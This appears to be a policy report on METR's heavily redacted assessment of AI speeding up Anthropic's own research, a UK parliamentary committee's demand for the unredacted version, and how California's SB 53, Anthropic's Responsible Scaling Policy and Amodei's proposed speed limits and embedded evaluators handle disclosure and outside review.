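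METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if people do their own tasks much faster, the company may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

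The news agency AP (2026) summarized the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, because the evidence is much thinner for open-ended work.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

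The redactions matter most for forecasting whether AI research will keep speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. That finding may have the greatest consequences for policy, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. An outsider can argue with METR about the benchmark trend but has far less to go on when judging whether it will continue.

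Anthropic let METR publish some valuable data. Mowshowitz argues that the trend among public models alone could be explained as a single jump when the company's Mythos model arrived, but that the newer internal models' scores make this explanation much harder to sustain. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in order to have the assessment at all. He also suggested that Congress should ask for the full version, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

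Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

METR and Anthropic broadly agree on the conclusions, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic was suppressing a result it disliked. But their agreement doesn't help anyone who hasn't seen the evidence to check it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it, so other experts might have read the same data differently.

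### The UK committee's request

On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade asked Anthropic for the complete assessment, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. White (2026) declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, saying it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not explain individual cuts. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. White also said the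 findings were serious and the committee was right to examine them, and pointed to the safety legislation Amodei had proposed.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that reasons for not publishing commercial material did not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, Anthropic had not publicly answered this second request.

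Competition is a good argument against publication. If the missing evidence shows which parts of AI research speed up most, or which obstacles Anthropic has overcome, rivals could use it to decide where to focus their effort. That would cost Anthropic money and could speed up a race that the company says it wants to slow. Because its commercial interest and its stated safety interest favour the same redactions, outsiders cannot tell which was the reason for a given cut. Anthropic could have helped them by explaining each one, as Byrne first asked.

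The argument against confidential sharing is much weaker. Anthropic has already shown the material to one outside organisation, METR, so it evidently trusts some outsiders with it. A committee of politicians differs from METR in that more people might read the document, Anthropic would have less power to hold them to an agreement, and other legislatures might make the same request. White raises none of these points in the letter, and most of them are reasons to set conditions, such as a supervised reading by named members, rather than to refuse.

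The committee might also gain less than it hopes. If METR's researchers could not settle what some of the data meant after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's staff, a few MPs are unlikely to do so from the document alone. They would need technical advisers, and the government's AI Security Institute would be an obvious place to find them because it already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. A confidential reading with expert help would give Parliament a real check on METR's judgement and do far less competitive harm than publication. Anthropic has yet to say why this would not work.

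### Whether external review is now compulsory

METR's finding of roughly doubled progress bears on the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in the stock-market filing reported by Zinner that it had met the threshold.

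The external review requirement applies to Risk Reports that cover a highly capable model and are significantly redacted, so Anthropic's November statement that it had met the threshold does not trigger the requirement by itself. METR's assessment was heavily redacted, but it is not a Risk Report, so the requirement does not apply to it. METR also reviewed two sections of the August report, but that report came out before Anthropic's statement, which did not make those reviews compulsory retroactively.

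The duty could first apply to the next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027. Anthropic could still avoid it by maintaining that no particular model has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, the duty would depend on whether the report is significantly redacted. That will be hard to deny if Anthropic removes the same kind of evidence on research speed that it removed from METR's assessment. White and McCandlish have both conceded that such cuts make METR's work hard to check, and McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the people who can declare a report significantly redacted.

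## What Anthropic wants the law to require companies to publish

A law could remove some of Anthropic's discretion over redaction and outside review. Since July 2025, the company has asked governments to require disclosure from it and its largest competitors. In 2026, it also asked for outside inspection and limits on the pace of development.

### The July 2025 proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) outlined rules that a state, a national government or an international body could adopt. They would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic did not set a final cut-off but suggested around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

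Covered companies would have to publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how they assess and reduce unreasonable risks, including weapons risks and harm from misaligned models acting on their own. Anthropic compared this document to its RSP. Covered companies would also have to certify that they were following the framework and publish a system card at each deployment summarising their tests, the results and their safeguards.

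Anthropic proposed different redaction rules for the framework and for system cards. For the framework, it wanted "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information", which could cover almost anything. For system cards, it mentioned only information that could compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model. On a literal reading, a company could not have redacted a trade secret from a system card. Later, both California's law and Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 allowed companies to redact trade secrets from both kinds of document.

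Anthropic also wanted the law to forbid a company from lying about its compliance with its framework, partly to protect whistleblowers. Many existing protections cover employees who report a breach of the law, but a company that ignores a voluntary policy may not have broken any law. If lying about compliance were illegal, an employee who exposed the lie would be reporting a legal violation. When Anthropic restated the proposal in December 2025, it added that companies should not be allowed to punish employees who raise concerns about violations.

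Anthropic asked for disclosure rather than fixed safety standards. It argued that methods for testing models go out of date within months, that agreement on standards could take years, and that published frameworks would meanwhile give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. This argument is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to avoid standards altogether, since legislators could set a required outcome or let a regulator update the tests. If the law requires only disclosure, a company can comply fully by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

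### California's SB 53

California had already tried a more demanding approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to do so. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill became law on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

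Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. Its main argument was that without a legal requirement, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals.

The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services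 summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and the state keeps these summaries confidential.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own framework. The maximum is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which these duties apply, so a single fine would be a weak deterrent.

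### How the law compares with the RSP

| Point | SB 53 | RSP version 3.4 | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey federal or state law | An open-ended list that includes contracts and other confidential business information | SB 53 |
| Explaining redactions | The developer must describe the character and justification of a redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly | SB 53 on reasons, the RSP on disclosing that a redaction exists |
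| Keeping the full text | Five years | The redaction rule sets no period | SB 53 |
| Timing of changes | Within 30 days of a material change | On or before the day any change takes effect | RSP |
| Explaining changes | The developer must publish a justification | Anthropic must log the differences | SB 53 |

SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on redaction, where the policy leaves the company the most discretion. For example, a contract with a supplier can justify a redaction under the RSP but is not by itself a ground for one under the law. The RSP gives readers better notice of changes because they learn of a change by the time it applies. A developer that meets only the legal minimum could operate under a materially weaker framework for almost a month before telling anyone.

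The law's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with that section of the code. California does not require anything like Anthropic's full Risk Reports, so this stricter rule probably doesn't apply to most of the redactions that outside reviewers have examined. METR is not a developer, so the law doesn't require it to publish its assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

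The ban on misleading statements is broader and applies to any document. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A Risk Report could therefore violate the ban if its redactions left the public text misleading. The developer would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

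### Why the legal framework is a separate document

Anthropic published its framework under SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, though it could have used the RSP instead. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet detailed how it would comply.

The compliance framework covers some risks for which the current RSP has no threshold. Anthropic says it deals with cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, as well as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Most importantly, California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework, while a promise that appears only in the RSP remains voluntary.

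Anthropic says it keeps the two documents separate because they have different purposes. It wants the RSP to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law, and to stay focused on the gravest risks. The RSP also defines catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold, whereas SB 53 sets one at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

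These are sensible reasons, but the split also lets Anthropic revise the RSP without being legally required to justify material changes. It rewrote the policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. If the RSP had been its legal framework, the law would still have allowed the rewrite as long as Anthropic published the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both on the first day. The main difference is that Anthropic could have been fined for breaking the old promises before it changed the text.

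Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures companies cannot quietly abandon such commitments later. This is true of the duty to publish, which a company cannot drop. But a company can still weaken the promises in its framework if it does so openly. SB 53 therefore addresses the complaint that Anthropic made its 2025 changes quietly, but does little about the 2026 complaint that Anthropic had broken its word.

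### Objections and Anthropic's replies

One objection is that a disclosure law suits a company that already discloses. Anthropic has said that SB 53 formalises things it was already doing, so the law required little new work from Anthropic but made its rivals do the same things. After Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Dave Karpf, who writes about the manifestos of technology executives, raised a broader version of this concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

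Anthropic argues that a legal minimum binds everyone, including Anthropic if it later wants to publish less. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. A rule can serve both Anthropic and the public, so the company's interest in it is a weak argument against it. But that interest is a reason to check whether Anthropic also supports rules that would put it at a disadvantage.

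The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, as Amodei has said it did. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. It also warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models. But legislators had by then dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In its endorsement, Anthropic did not ask them to reverse either change, though it may have pressed harder in private.

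The dropped audits are also relevant to the objection that SB 53 lets companies decide what to redact. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53's publication rules don't give any official a specific right to request the full text, but they require companies to keep it for five years, so it would still exist if a court or investigator later sought it.

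The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, by contrast, objected that the same rule required too much disclosure. They argued that the state should exempt trade secrets and other confidential information altogether, rather than make companies justify each redaction. This exemption would have made it harder for readers to tell whether a company had withheld evidence or had none.

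The groups also objected to exempting smaller developers, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Startups, meanwhile, dispute that revenue thresholds spare them from higher compliance burdens, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Anthropic defends the exemption by saying that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models. This is plausible while training such models remains expensive, but will become less plausible if costs fall.

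Anthropic has changed its emphasis on the risk of conflicting state laws. In 2025 it presented state legislation as second best to a federal standard. By June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) opposed any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. Even then, Anthropic wanted the override limited to specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing. A company that mainly wanted one easy set of rules would have little reason to take this position.

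### From disclosure to inspection and speed limits

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough but had felt like all that was possible. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced the new framework and said the framework went beyond California and New York law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

Under the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic proposed that these reports should allow a member of the public to reach a similar conclusion about the overall level of risk as someone with access to everything the developer knows. The RSP's redaction rule doesn't include this test. Developers could redact trade secrets and material that would compromise safety or security, but only as far as necessary, and they would have to note the nature of each redaction.

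Under the proposed law, an independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and system cards, use its most capable models, and publish a review of whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they affected anything important. The RSP requires Anthropic to obtain such a review only in limited circumstances, but the law would make it routine.

The framework also calls for penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, which would fix the main weakness of California's $1 million cap. One of several enforcement options Anthropic included would let a government agency seek to block new deployments until a developer corrected its violations.

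Amodei went further on 30 November 2026. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human involvement
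- pacing the frontier of AI

The proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

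Outsiders could not check a waiting period from published documents alone, because they would need to know which models a company was using for its own research. That is close to the information Anthropic considers most commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators could see it, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. This is a larger concession than supporting a disclosure law that mostly requires what Anthropic already publishes.

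#### Whether a public body would see redacted material

Under the June framework, a public body would be sure to see the unredacted reports only if it acted as the evaluator, a job Anthropic says a government agency would ideally be able to do. An agency that wasn't the evaluator would receive incident reports and could request detailed security documents, but it would judge a developer's risks from the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews. The framework doesn't expressly give the agency or legislatures a right to see the passages missing from those documents, so a similar law would not by itself have entitled the UK committee to the report Anthropic withheld.

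Embedded evaluators might not change this, since someone with an employee's access may also have an employee's duty of confidentiality. Whether they could pass redacted material to a regulator would depend on who employed them and what the law let them share. It would be simpler to revive the power in SB 1047 and let a named public authority request the unredacted text in confidence. Anthropic already accepts that arrangement for its security documents, which are at least as sensitive as most of what it removes from a Risk Report.
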